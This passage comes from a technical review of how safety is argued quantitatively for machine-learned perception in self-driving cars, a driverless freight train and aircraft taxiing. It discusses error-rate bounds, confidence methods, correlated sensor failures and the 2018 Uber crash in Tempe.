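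A likely reason is how the method treats cells that contain no recorded data. The correct label for these cells is unknown, so the method takes a vote among the model's own answers. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method accepts the wrong answer as correct and counts the cell as free of errors. Dong and colleagues state that they assume the model does better than random guessing in every cell, and they hope later research will relax this assumption.

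The upper bounds are doubtful too. The first example's bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance, but the printed bound matches adding 1.96 times the variance itself. Either the variance column actually contains standard deviations, or the calculation omitted the square root. If the printed variance is right, the bound should be about 0.88%.

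Photographs would need an impossibly large number of cells, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a short list of features, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a sample of cells. They also assume that the random inputs are spread evenly within each cell. A cell where one input in a million fails adds almost nothing to the sum, so a good result is little assurance against someone looking for that input.

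### Inside and outside the intended scope

The approach of Kläs and colleagues needs only two regions. One contains the inputs that the component is meant for, such as stop signs on public streets in Germany, and the other contains everything else. Testing can give a failure rate for the first region. There is no way to draw a representative sample of everything else, so they assume that the component always fails there:

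P(failure) ≤ (failure rate within scope) × (1 − share of use out of scope) + (share of use out of scope)

In their example, 0.05% of use is out of scope, perhaps because the car has crossed into France or Germany has redesigned the sign. They would estimate that share from expert judgement and records of where cars have been and how often signs have changed, and would let it grow over time.

They then give credit for two safeguards. A monitor checks the component's answers while the car is driving and flags doubtful ones, so that the car can slow down or hand over to the driver. If the monitor catches 85 of 200 misses in testing, they can claim with 99.99% confidence that it catches at least 30%. A GPS check detects nearly every trip abroad, which they take to be half of all use outside the scope. The table shows how each step changes the upper bound that the test on stop-sign images has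 to achieve, if the overall target stays at 0.2%:

| What the argument includes | Bound needed with perfect labels | Bound needed if 1 label in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also 0.05% of use out of scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also a monitor that catches 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also a GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

If a developer accounted for wrong labels and use outside the scope but had no safeguards, the bound of 0.05% would allow only about 25 misses in 100,000 images. A developer who ignored both problems would have allowed 148.

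The share of use outside the scope is the weakest number, since it rests partly on opinion and is included directly in the total. Kläs and colleagues give credit for the GPS check because its effect is easy to estimate. They recommend more sophisticated software for recognising unfamiliar inputs as a final safeguard, but wouldn't count it in the calculation because nobody has a representative set of unfamiliar inputs to test it on. Test data also limits the credit for the monitor, because the better the component is, the fewer misses there are to test the monitor on and the less credit it can be given.

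### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A bound at 99.99% confidence supports only one of the many claims in a safety case, and some of the others rest on judgement alone. If ten claims all have to be true, and engineers have 95% confidence in each, their confidence that all ten are true is about 60% if the claims are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they aren't.

Several researchers use subjective logic to handle such combinations. This gives each claim an opinion instead of a single probability. An opinion is made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In CUBICS, which uses the same system, the opinion that the detector will find a person in fog at dawn or dusk is 0.21 belief, 0.71 disbelief and 0.08 uncertainty. With no data, the opinion would be pure uncertainty. This distinguishes an untested detector from one that fails half the time, whereas a single probability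 of 50% could describe either.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to assess whether a machine-learned function meets its safety requirements. According to Pai, this line of work suggests the method could also help set target values for metrics, but does not explain how.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a whole argument. The extended method assigns an opinion to each piece of evidence and each step of reasoning, then uses a set of rules to combine these opinions, working up to the top claim. One rule applies when all the sub-claims must be true, another when any one is enough, and others when several pieces of evidence bear on the same claim. In the paper's example, three pieces of evidence have beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and each step of reasoning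 has a belief of 0.95. The top claim then has 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. Even with perfect evidence, its belief would be only 0.86, because the steps of reasoning leave some doubt.

The inputs in this example are illustrative. In real use, experts would have to supply many of them, including an opinion on every step of reasoning. Most of the rules also require evidence from separate sources, and Herd, Kelly and colleagues admit that real arguments often violate this, for instance when several metrics come from the same dataset. This is normal for a trained detector, whose recall, precision and position errors are usually all measured on one test set, so all three measurements are wrong if the people in that set are unrepresentative.

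### Writing the doubts down

Some doubts are more useful when put into words than when expressed as numbers. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, with the defeater "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". For a claim about a detector's miss rate, the defeaters might include "unless the 3,000 frames came from 100 approaches" and "unless the team chose this version because it did best on the test set". The developers must then find evidence that rules out each defeater, change the claim, or openly accept the remaining risk.

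Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 publications and found that teams often record defeaters (doubts about a safety argument) inconsistently or not at all, so a later reviewer can't tell who raised a doubt or why someone dismissed it. They propose a card for recording both, along with the affected part of the system, the remaining risk and the events that should reopen the question. They have tried the cards on two case studies but haven't yet studied how other teams use them.

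fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes software that counts defeaters and calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty from the counts. A label of 15/29 on a claim means that the developers have ruled out 15 of its 29 defeaters. But counting gives a trivial defeater the same weight as a fatal one, and the count changes if somebody splits one defeater into three. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025) instead include defeaters in the subjective-logic calculation, so that each one can affect the claim it challenges.

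### Can anyone trust a confidence figure?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then made small changes to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the methods, including one that used an early form of the subjective-logic approach. The other three had no published example they could adapt.

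In one of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, a system had 21 hazards and good evidence for its safety argument, and the method rated the argument's sufficiency at 0.80. They then replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested the hazard was still there. The rating fell only to 0.77, and the method still accepted the argument. When they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the rating fell to 0.08 and the method rejected the argument.

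Another method calculated 89% confidence that a system was safe when the engineers had 85% confidence in their list of hazards. With only 0.1% confidence in the list, the method still gave 86%. A third method could give the highest score to a hazard list by two engineers known to be incompetent, if they worked independently and someone had kept a record of their training.

The evidence for the methods was thin. One group had run an experiment with 31 master's students, and another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway argue that the burden of proof lies with those who propose a method, and that nobody should use one of these figures to decide whether to deploy a critical system without strong evidence that the figures are trustworthy. They don't claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong.

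The most detailed reply is *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025). In its approach, reviewers first raise and resolve defeaters, then check that the argument is logically sound, and only then estimate how much confidence it deserves. An argument would fail before that last step if there were strong evidence of a remaining hazard, or if nobody believed its hazard list. If someone did the calculation anyway, the method would multiply confidence in the list by confidence in the rest of the argument, so 0.1% confidence in the list would leave less than 0.1% confidence in the argument's top-level claim.

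This deals with the extreme cases but is less reassuring about a claim that reviewers accept with, say, 60% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby say that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many, so someone has to check the individual figures as well as the total.

Bloomfield and Rushby are also unconvincing about how hazards are counted. Two sub-claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If engineers split the first into ten parts, each still at 95%, the average rises to 91%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because splitting a test campaign into ten would lower confidence in each part, and the total would then change "not … wildly but appropriately". This can be checked with the rule for tests without failures. By that rule, 3,000 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but 300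 give only 26%. With ten parts at 26% and the other sub-claim at 50%, the average falls from 72.5% to 28%. Some reduction is reasonable, since ten separate claims are harder to establish than one claim about the average, but that is a large change to get from dividing the same results differently.

Newer methods avoid some of the old problems. In the 2026 version of subjective logic, if a claim requires all hazards to be under control and disbelief that one of them is under control is 0.9, disbelief in the whole claim is at least 0.9, so good evidence about the other hazards can't hide the problem. But neither that work nor Bloomfield and Rushby's reply includes the kind of study Graydon and Holloway asked for, such as a test of whether different analysts reach similar figures for the same argument, or whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents.

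Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their figures for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth its cost, with logic and defeaters still the main test. One of their formulas shows why confidence matters even when the estimated accident rate is very low:

overall risk = (confidence in the argument × risk if it is right) + (doubt about the argument × risk if it is wrong)

Suppose engineers are 99% confident in an argument that a system will average one collision in a million hours. If the argument is wrong, the rate would be one in 1,000 hours. The overall estimate is then one collision in about 91,000 hours. A detector ten times as good would improve that only to one in 99,000, while raising confidence in the argument to 99.9% would give one in 500,000.

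## When can error probabilities be multiplied?

Most published arguments that connect a modest component error rate to a very low accident rate rely on multiplying error probabilities. Pai goes from one missed image in ten to one missed sign in 20,000 because missing a sign takes seven misses, and the product of seven small probabilities is tiny. Car developers make the same argument about sensors. If the camera and the radar each rarely miss a pedestrian, they should almost never miss the same one.

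For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has happened)

Independence is the extra assumption that A does not change the probability of B, so the plain probability of B can replace the conditional one. If a detector misses 10% of images overall, but 90% of the images that come straight after a miss, the chance of two misses in a row is 9%. Assuming independence would give 1%.

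### Signs the detector never recognises

Suppose the runway-sign detector can't recognise 1% of signs at all, perhaps because they are faded, and misses each of the others in 9% of images. Its overall miss rate is 9.9%, which meets Pai's requirement of 10%. But the system fails to confirm at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the permitted rate of one in 5,000.

If the detector misses recognisable signs in 10% of images, only about one sign in 6,700 can be unrecognisable before the system exceeds its target. That proportion would raise the average miss rate by little more than 0.01 percentage points. Pai's test of 26,393 images has a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points, so it cannot reveal them.

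Much weaker correlation matters too. Suppose each sign has its own miss rate, averaging 10% across signs. The more these rates vary, the more strongly misses of the same sign are correlated. In the table, the rates are assumed to follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

| Correlation between images of the same sign | Chance of failing to confirm a sign |
|---|---|
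| 0 (independent) | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,500 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 460 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 120 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 14 |

A correlation only slightly above 0.01 is enough to break the target.

Pai's defence is that independence is assumed only to set the requirements, which developers must then verify on realistic sequences. This works for the requirement that limits the chance of failing to confirm a sign to two in 10,000, because the detector in the example would fail a test of whole approaches against that limit. But the detector would still meet the per-image requirement, even on realistic sequences, because an average miss rate is the same whether the misses are scattered or concentrated on a few signs.

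Pai also argues that the requirements represent the worst tolerable case, because random misses lie between perfect detection and constant failure. But a detector that always misses the same signs is worse than one that misses equally often but at random, so a detector can meet the per-image limit and still be intolerable.

The per-image limit isn't necessary for safety either. A detector that missed every sign in the first five images, when the sign is furthest away, and found it in the other seven would have a miss rate of 42% but still confirm every sign. Once developers have tested enough whole approaches, the safety argument no longer depends on the 10% limit, though the limit is still a useful target for training the network.

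### Cars the detector never recognises

The ISCaP case study has the same weakness. Salay and colleagues calculated that the detector produces a dangerous number of misses on at most one approach in 10,000. If the detector never recognises one in every 1,000 stopped cars, those cars alone would produce ten times the calculated rate, which means a possible crash every 12.5 hours instead of every 125.

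These unrecognisable cars would raise the measured miss rate only from 5.2% to about 5.3%. Even if each of the 1,546 test frames had shown a different car, there would be a 21% chance that none was unrecognisable. Showing that a crash takes more misses does not help either, because the detector misses an unrecognisable car in every frame.

Salay and colleagues suggest a different formula for unusual cars. If one miss means that every later frame is a miss too, the chance of a dangerous sequence equals the chance that the detector can't recognise the car. This fixes the formula, but the share of unrecognisable cars is then the most important number in the argument. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below one in 10,000, developers would need to test about 30,000 different cars without finding an unrecognisable one.

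### Multiplying across sensors

If a camera system and a separate radar system each fail on one occasion in 10,000, and their failures are independent, then both fail together on one occasion in 100 million (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸).

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases much of its case for safety on multiplying error probabilities. Its *True Redundancy* describes a car with two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds a complete model of the surroundings and can drive the car by itself. The more common design fuses data from all the sensors into one model. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) criticizes that design because fused sensors may have overlapping views but aren't independent. It gives the examples of mud on the camera lens and a large metal plate on the road that confuses the radar.

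Mobileye claims that a fused system needs hundreds of millions of hours of data for validation, while the channels in its own system need only tens of thousands. These figures are consistent with multiplying the channels' error probabilities. By the rule for tests without failures, it takes 30,000 hours to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and 300 million hours to support 10⁻⁸. The entire reduction in validation data therefore depends on the channels failing independently. In Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the two channels to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, and asks how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison is fair for software bugs, but falling into water together would disable both phones. Neither Mobileye page gives a measured rate of joint failures.

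The swimming pool is what engineers call a common cause, a single condition that makes both channels fail. Bloomfield and colleagues write that a safety case should address doubts about common causes, such as reliance on a shared external system like GPS, or sensors that perform poorly in similar situations. If just 1% of the camera's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, the two fail together at least once in a million occasions, which is 100 times the rate given by multiplication.

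Multiplying hourly failure rates overestimates how often brief, independent failures coincide. It counts a camera failure at 10:05 and a radar failure at 10:50 as simultaneous, even if the first ended before the second began. This caution does not protect against common causes, which make the channels fail at the same moment.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the Mobileye paper that introduced the RSS rules, assumes only that two subsystems fail together at most *c* times as often as independence would predict. If three subsystems each fail with probability *p* and the car follows the majority, the chance of a wrong decision is at most 3*cp*². The paper acknowledges that fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that the errors differ, because the camera misses real objects while lidar reports false ones when particles in the air reflect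 its light. That argument is reasonable for light rain, but thick fog also shortens lidar's range, so both sensors could miss the same car.

The factor *c* also gets harder to keep small as the subsystems improve. If 1% of failures are shared, *c* is about 100 when each subsystem fails once in 10,000 occasions, and about 1,000 when each fails once in 100,000.

A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions but not for questions like where the lane is. Slides from Mobileye propose a "guardian" that checks the primary system's answer and switches to a fallback if it rejects that answer. If the primary system, guardian and fallback each fail with probability ε, the combination fails with a probability proportional to ε², but again only if the failures are independent. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 has a related design, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). It switches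 to a safe fallback path if the car violates at least two safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor channel. This guards against an error in one channel, but not against several channels missing the same pedestrian.

### Why separate development isn't enough

Software engineers faced this question long before self-driving cars, when some proposed having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported testing 27 versions of a missile-defence program, written independently by students at two American universities, on a million inputs each. Six versions never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently.

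Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation in 1985, which Littlewood and Miller extended in 1989. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts, even if their authors never communicated.

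The same applies to detectors. Suppose 1% of images are hard, and two detectors each miss half the pedestrians in those images and 0.5% in the rest. Each detector misses about 1% overall, so multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both miss the same pedestrian. The actual chance is about 1 in 400, and nearly all of the joint misses are in the hard images.

Littlewood and Miller considered the case where the two versions come from different development methods, so that different inputs are hard for each. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If each detector in the example has its own 1% of hard images, with no overlap, both miss the same pedestrian about one time in 13,000, which is less often than if their misses were independent.

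This is the best theoretical argument for combining cameras with radar and lidar. The combination helps when the sensors have different weaknesses, which is more likely for physically different sensors than for two networks looking at the same image. But someone still has to show that the hard cases differ. A person lying on a dark road may be difficult for a camera to detect and may also reflect radar poorly.

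### How correlated are trained networks?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often pairs of neural networks made errors on the same images. The tasks included recognising handwritten letters and sorting small photographs into ten categories. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Changing a network's structure or starting values made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate images reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65, but also made them less accurate.

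In the letter experiment with separate training images, each network was wrong about 10% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.58, and both networks were wrong on about 6.5% of the letters, while multiplying their error rates would give 1.1%. The correlation was close to 1 on the images that were easiest for the networks. A few of those images may have been mislabeled, in which case two correct answers would count as a shared error.

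Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors. They reduced the average correlation to zero, but only by making the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, to crudely imitate different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still far from independent. They caution that none of this applies directly to real cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more than two views of a digit.

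If two channels each fail with a small probability *p*, and their failures have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

The table applies this to two channels that each fail once in 10,000 occasions.

| Correlation | Both channels fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 990,000 | 99 times |
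| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 1 in 17,000 | 1.7 times |

Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that it would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames to show directly that a car's perception is safe enough. They assume that the car must be ten times safer than a human driver, who is involved in a fatal accident about once in 250 million kilometres, and that perception may account for half of the permitted risk. With two independent channels, 52 million frames would be enough. With a correlation of 0.01 between the channels, the number rises to 37 billion.

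Developers could try to prove that the correlation between component errors is low enough to multiply their probabilities, but Gottschalk and colleagues show that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸ at 95% confidence, their formula gives about 270 million trials, compared with 300 million trials without a failure for a direct test.

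Some shared failures are hard to notice while they are happening. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults, which make sensors report different positions for the same object, although each sensor appears to work correctly. It also describes faults that combine an external disturbance with wear inside a sensor. The symptoms can look like ordinary clutter in the scene, so software designed to detect single faults may miss them.

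### Six cameras on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) takes multiplication further than the car examples do. It assesses the obstacle detector of a freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board. The detector may wrongly report a clear track at most once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

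The basic module has two cameras, one connected to a neural network and the other to conventional image-processing software. It reports an obstacle if either channel does. With each channel missing 4% of obstacles, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. The train meets an obstacle or degraded viewing conditions about twice a day, so one module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, more than 1,000 times the limit. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match its own inputs.)

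The full system has three modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track. All six channels therefore have to miss the same obstacle:

(2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

That is about 300 times better than the target, even though each channel misses one obstacle in 25. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that cameras alone could be safe enough.

Their argument for independence is convincing for the hardware, because the two channels in a module have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. They expect at least one channel to recognise when fog or snow has spoiled the image, and the train then stops. For the recognition software, they propose using an algorithm to identify which pixels were essential to each channel's answer, then a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets are related. They report no results from this test.

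Even a successful test wouldn't show that the channels fail independently, because it compares what the channels rely on rather than when they fail. Two channels could rely on different parts of an image and both fail to detect a grey boulder at dusk. The calculation also requires independence among all six channels, which tests on pairs can't establish.

The limit leaves very little room for shared blind spots. At two obstacles a day, it allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle only about once in 830,000 obstacles. If one obstacle in 10,000 is of a kind that no channel can recognise, such misses will happen about 80 times as often as the limit allows.

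Gleirscher and colleagues propose a way to look for blind spots. They group images that a channel treats as equivalent, then draw obstacle images at random from a large database until every known group has appeared. If enough further draws turn up no obstacle outside those groups, any missing group must be rare. But to rule out a shared blind spot as common as one in 830,000 at 95% confidence, they would need about 2.5 million independent images of obstacles. With that many images, they could test all six channels together and would not need to multiply the channels' error probabilities.

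### Doing without independence

Developers can avoid assuming that frames are independent by counting each encounter as one success or failure. The 15,000 failure-free approaches needed for the runway signs amount to 180,000 images, at twelve images per approach. That is about seven times as many as Pai's per-image test requires, but the result holds no matter how the misses within an approach are correlated.

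A simpler check can show whether the problem is serious. If a detector misses 5.2% of frames independently, it should miss both frames in about 0.27% of consecutive pairs. If recordings show it missing both in 3% of pairs, the binomial formula is unsafe to use. A detector could pass this check and still never recognise a rare kind of car.

For sensors, developers can run both channels on the same drives and count joint failures. To count these, they need a separate record of what was there, because if both channels miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree and comparing them won't reveal the failure.

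Each camera failure then also tests the radar-lidar channel. Suppose the camera fails on 100 of a million occasions and the radar-lidar channel works correctly on all 100. With 95% confidence, the radar-lidar channel fails on at most 3% of the occasions when the camera fails, so the joint failure rate is at most about three in a million. This bound is far above 10⁻⁸, but it is about 30 times lower than the camera's failure rate and doesn't assume independence.

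Where there isn't enough data, engineers can add a common-cause term to the calculation. The usual version for hardware is the beta-factor model:

P(both fail) = β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*²

Here β is the fraction of each channel's failures that have a common cause. For hardware, engineers often use values of a few per cent, based on experience and checklists. Trained detectors don't have a comparable track record, and the correlations Gottschalk and colleagues measured suggest β could be far higher for similar networks.

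If β is 5% and each channel fails once in 10,000 occasions, both fail together about once in 200,000. Making each channel ten times more reliable then makes joint failures ten times rarer, not the hundred times rarer that multiplying their probabilities would give. Developers could get the same improvement by reducing β to 0.5%, for example by choosing sensors with different weaknesses or keeping the car off the road in thick fog.

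## Why can a system be unsafe when every component meets its target?

Accidents can happen when components fail, such as when a camera and a radar both miss the same pedestrian, but they also happen when every component does what its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers can't establish it by making each part reliable.

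### Safety as a control problem

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, illustrates this with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed would not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Earlier tests had confirmed this, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets and produced gas. When the liquid level in a connected vessel rose too high, a protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded. The protection system and the relief valves had all worked as designed.

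A fault tree built from the failure rates of valves and sensors would not have included this accident. Leveson argues that software makes such accidents more common, because it doesn't wear out like a valve. It usually causes harm by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a situation they misunderstood. She attributes most software-related losses to wrong or incomplete requirements, and testing a component against its requirements can't show that the requirements are wrong.

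Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on its picture of the current situation, and accidents happen when that picture or the resulting action is wrong. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method based on this idea, has four steps. Analysts list the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, identify control actions that would be unsafe, and look for scenarios that could lead to those actions. These scenarios include component failures, but also what Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes as unsafe interactions of components, "none of which may have failed".

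For an automated car, one unsafe control action is failing to brake when somebody is crossing the road ahead. The car might miss the person, detect them but predict their path incorrectly, or predict their path correctly and still not brake for some other reason.

There is some evidence that this kind of analysis finds problems older methods miss. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where an experienced team used HAZOP, a standard method for examining what would happen if flows, pressures or temperatures deviated from their intended values. The team recommended 436 actions but overlooked a requirement to shut a gas supply valve when another unit tripped, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team, which didn't know about the fire, applied STPA to the same plant, and Leveson considers the comparison favourable to STPA. It covers only one plant, and Leveson admits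 that few scientific comparisons exist. STPA also produces scenarios and requirements, not an accident rate, so it can't show that a car meets a limit of one collision in a million hours.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with lidar, radar, cameras and its own experimental driving software. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the car's logs to reconstruct what the software did.

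The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. The system tracked her from then on, but kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
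| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. Whenever the type changed, it ignored those positions and treated the object as new. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and vehicles and bicycles as usually following their lane. Its built-in predictions did not include pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

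Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. The car had detected the pedestrian more than three seconds before that deadline, but recognised the danger a second after the deadline had passed.

The software then suppressed braking for one second, as designed for emergencies that called for braking beyond the limits. During that second, it checked that the danger was real and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it didn't alert the operator, who was looking at a phone. If a collision was still unavoidable after that, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

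The delay itself probably made less difference than the late prediction. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres from her. Full braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h, but because braking could only build up gradually, the car would still have hit her at about 50 to 55 km/h. (These estimates ignore the extra time she would have had to walk clear of a slower car.)

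The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

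### What a miss rate would have shown

A false negative rate would have shown very little about this crash, because the rate depends on what counts as a detection. If the system only has to report an object in the right place, it detected her almost every time. If it also has to get the type of object right, it missed her every time. At ten frames a second, the vehicle's approach would count as 56 detections under the first definition and 56 misses under the second.

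Neither count includes the changes of type. If the system had classified her as a bicycle throughout, it would have been wrong just as often but would have kept her track history. Even that might not have saved her, because the software expected bicycles to follow their lane. Measuring how often an object's type changes during an approach would have been useful, but developers would only think to do it if they knew how the prediction software handled those changes.

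The car's logs recorded no sensor or system failures. ISCaP assumes that everything except perception works as designed, and in Tempe the prediction and braking software apparently did. ISCaP could have covered this crash if analysts had traced how changes in an object's classification affected the prediction software and listed repeated changes as a dangerous pattern.

Uber also knew about the hazard. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators sometimes met people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training prepared them for this. But Uber had not required the software to handle it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake even when braking could only reduce the severity of a collision. It also removed the delay and left Volvo's braking system switched on.

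### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. A detector with many false alarms can therefore make a car less safe even if it misses nothing, because developers may weaken the car's response to real dangers.

False alarms can also cause collisions directly. Suppose a car meets a dangerous obstacle once every ten hours, misses one in 10,000 of them and crashes every time it does. It also brakes hard for nothing once every 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these stops causes a rear-end collision. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold halves the misses but makes false alarms ten times as common:

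| Collisions per million hours | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| From missed obstacles | 10 | 5 |
| From needless braking | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 15 |

The miss rate alone isn't enough to choose between the thresholds, because the choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error causes. The lower threshold could still be the better choice if the missed obstacles are pedestrians and the rear-end collisions only dent bumpers.

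Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, make a similar point about recall. They model a car that must stop beside a pavement if a pedestrian is on it, and must not stop otherwise. A detector that always reported a pedestrian would have perfect recall, but the car would break the second rule whenever the pavement was empty. They conclude that maximising recall, the usual aim in safety-critical systems, isn't always the best way to meet a system's requirements. This depends on counting a needless stop as a violation too.

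Developers can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. Uber gradually shortened and then removed the braking delay, and reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies.

### The same component in different surroundings

A component's effect on safety also depends on where the system goes and how it behaves. If developers respond to a better detector by letting the car follow other vehicles more closely, the car may spend more time in situations where a miss is dangerous. If that time doubles while the miss rate halves, the expected number of dangerous misses stays the same.

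In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues describe a simulated model race car that uses lidar and a small neural network. The car fails a run if it hits the edge of the track or takes too long. If it starts each run well positioned, it fails at most 6.9% of runs with four right turns, but up to 33.8% of runs with four left turns. They suggest that the car might be acceptable on a clockwise circuit but needs more work before it drives an anticlockwise one.

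### Contracts between components

Engineers can also specify and model the interactions between components. One way to specify them is an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. Engineers then check that each component's guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the next. In Tempe, the path prediction depended on an object keeping the same type long enough to build up a history. With a written contract, engineers would have had to ask whether the classifier could guarantee that.

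A trained classifier can rarely guarantee anything without exception, but a contract can include a tolerable failure rate. If a safe stop depends on three contracts, and each is broken on at most one approach in 10,000, then at least one is broken on at most three approaches in 10,000. This limit holds even if the failures are correlated, because it comes from adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them. For it to apply to unsafe stops, the contracts must also be complete, meaning that the car always stops safely when all of them hold.

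Watson and colleagues point out that contracts can't be used to quantify a system's safety when a component doesn't meet them. If a contract allows position errors of up to 50 cm and the detector is sometimes wrong by 60 cm, we can't tell from the contract whether the car would crash once a year or once a century.

### From a table of confusions to a probability

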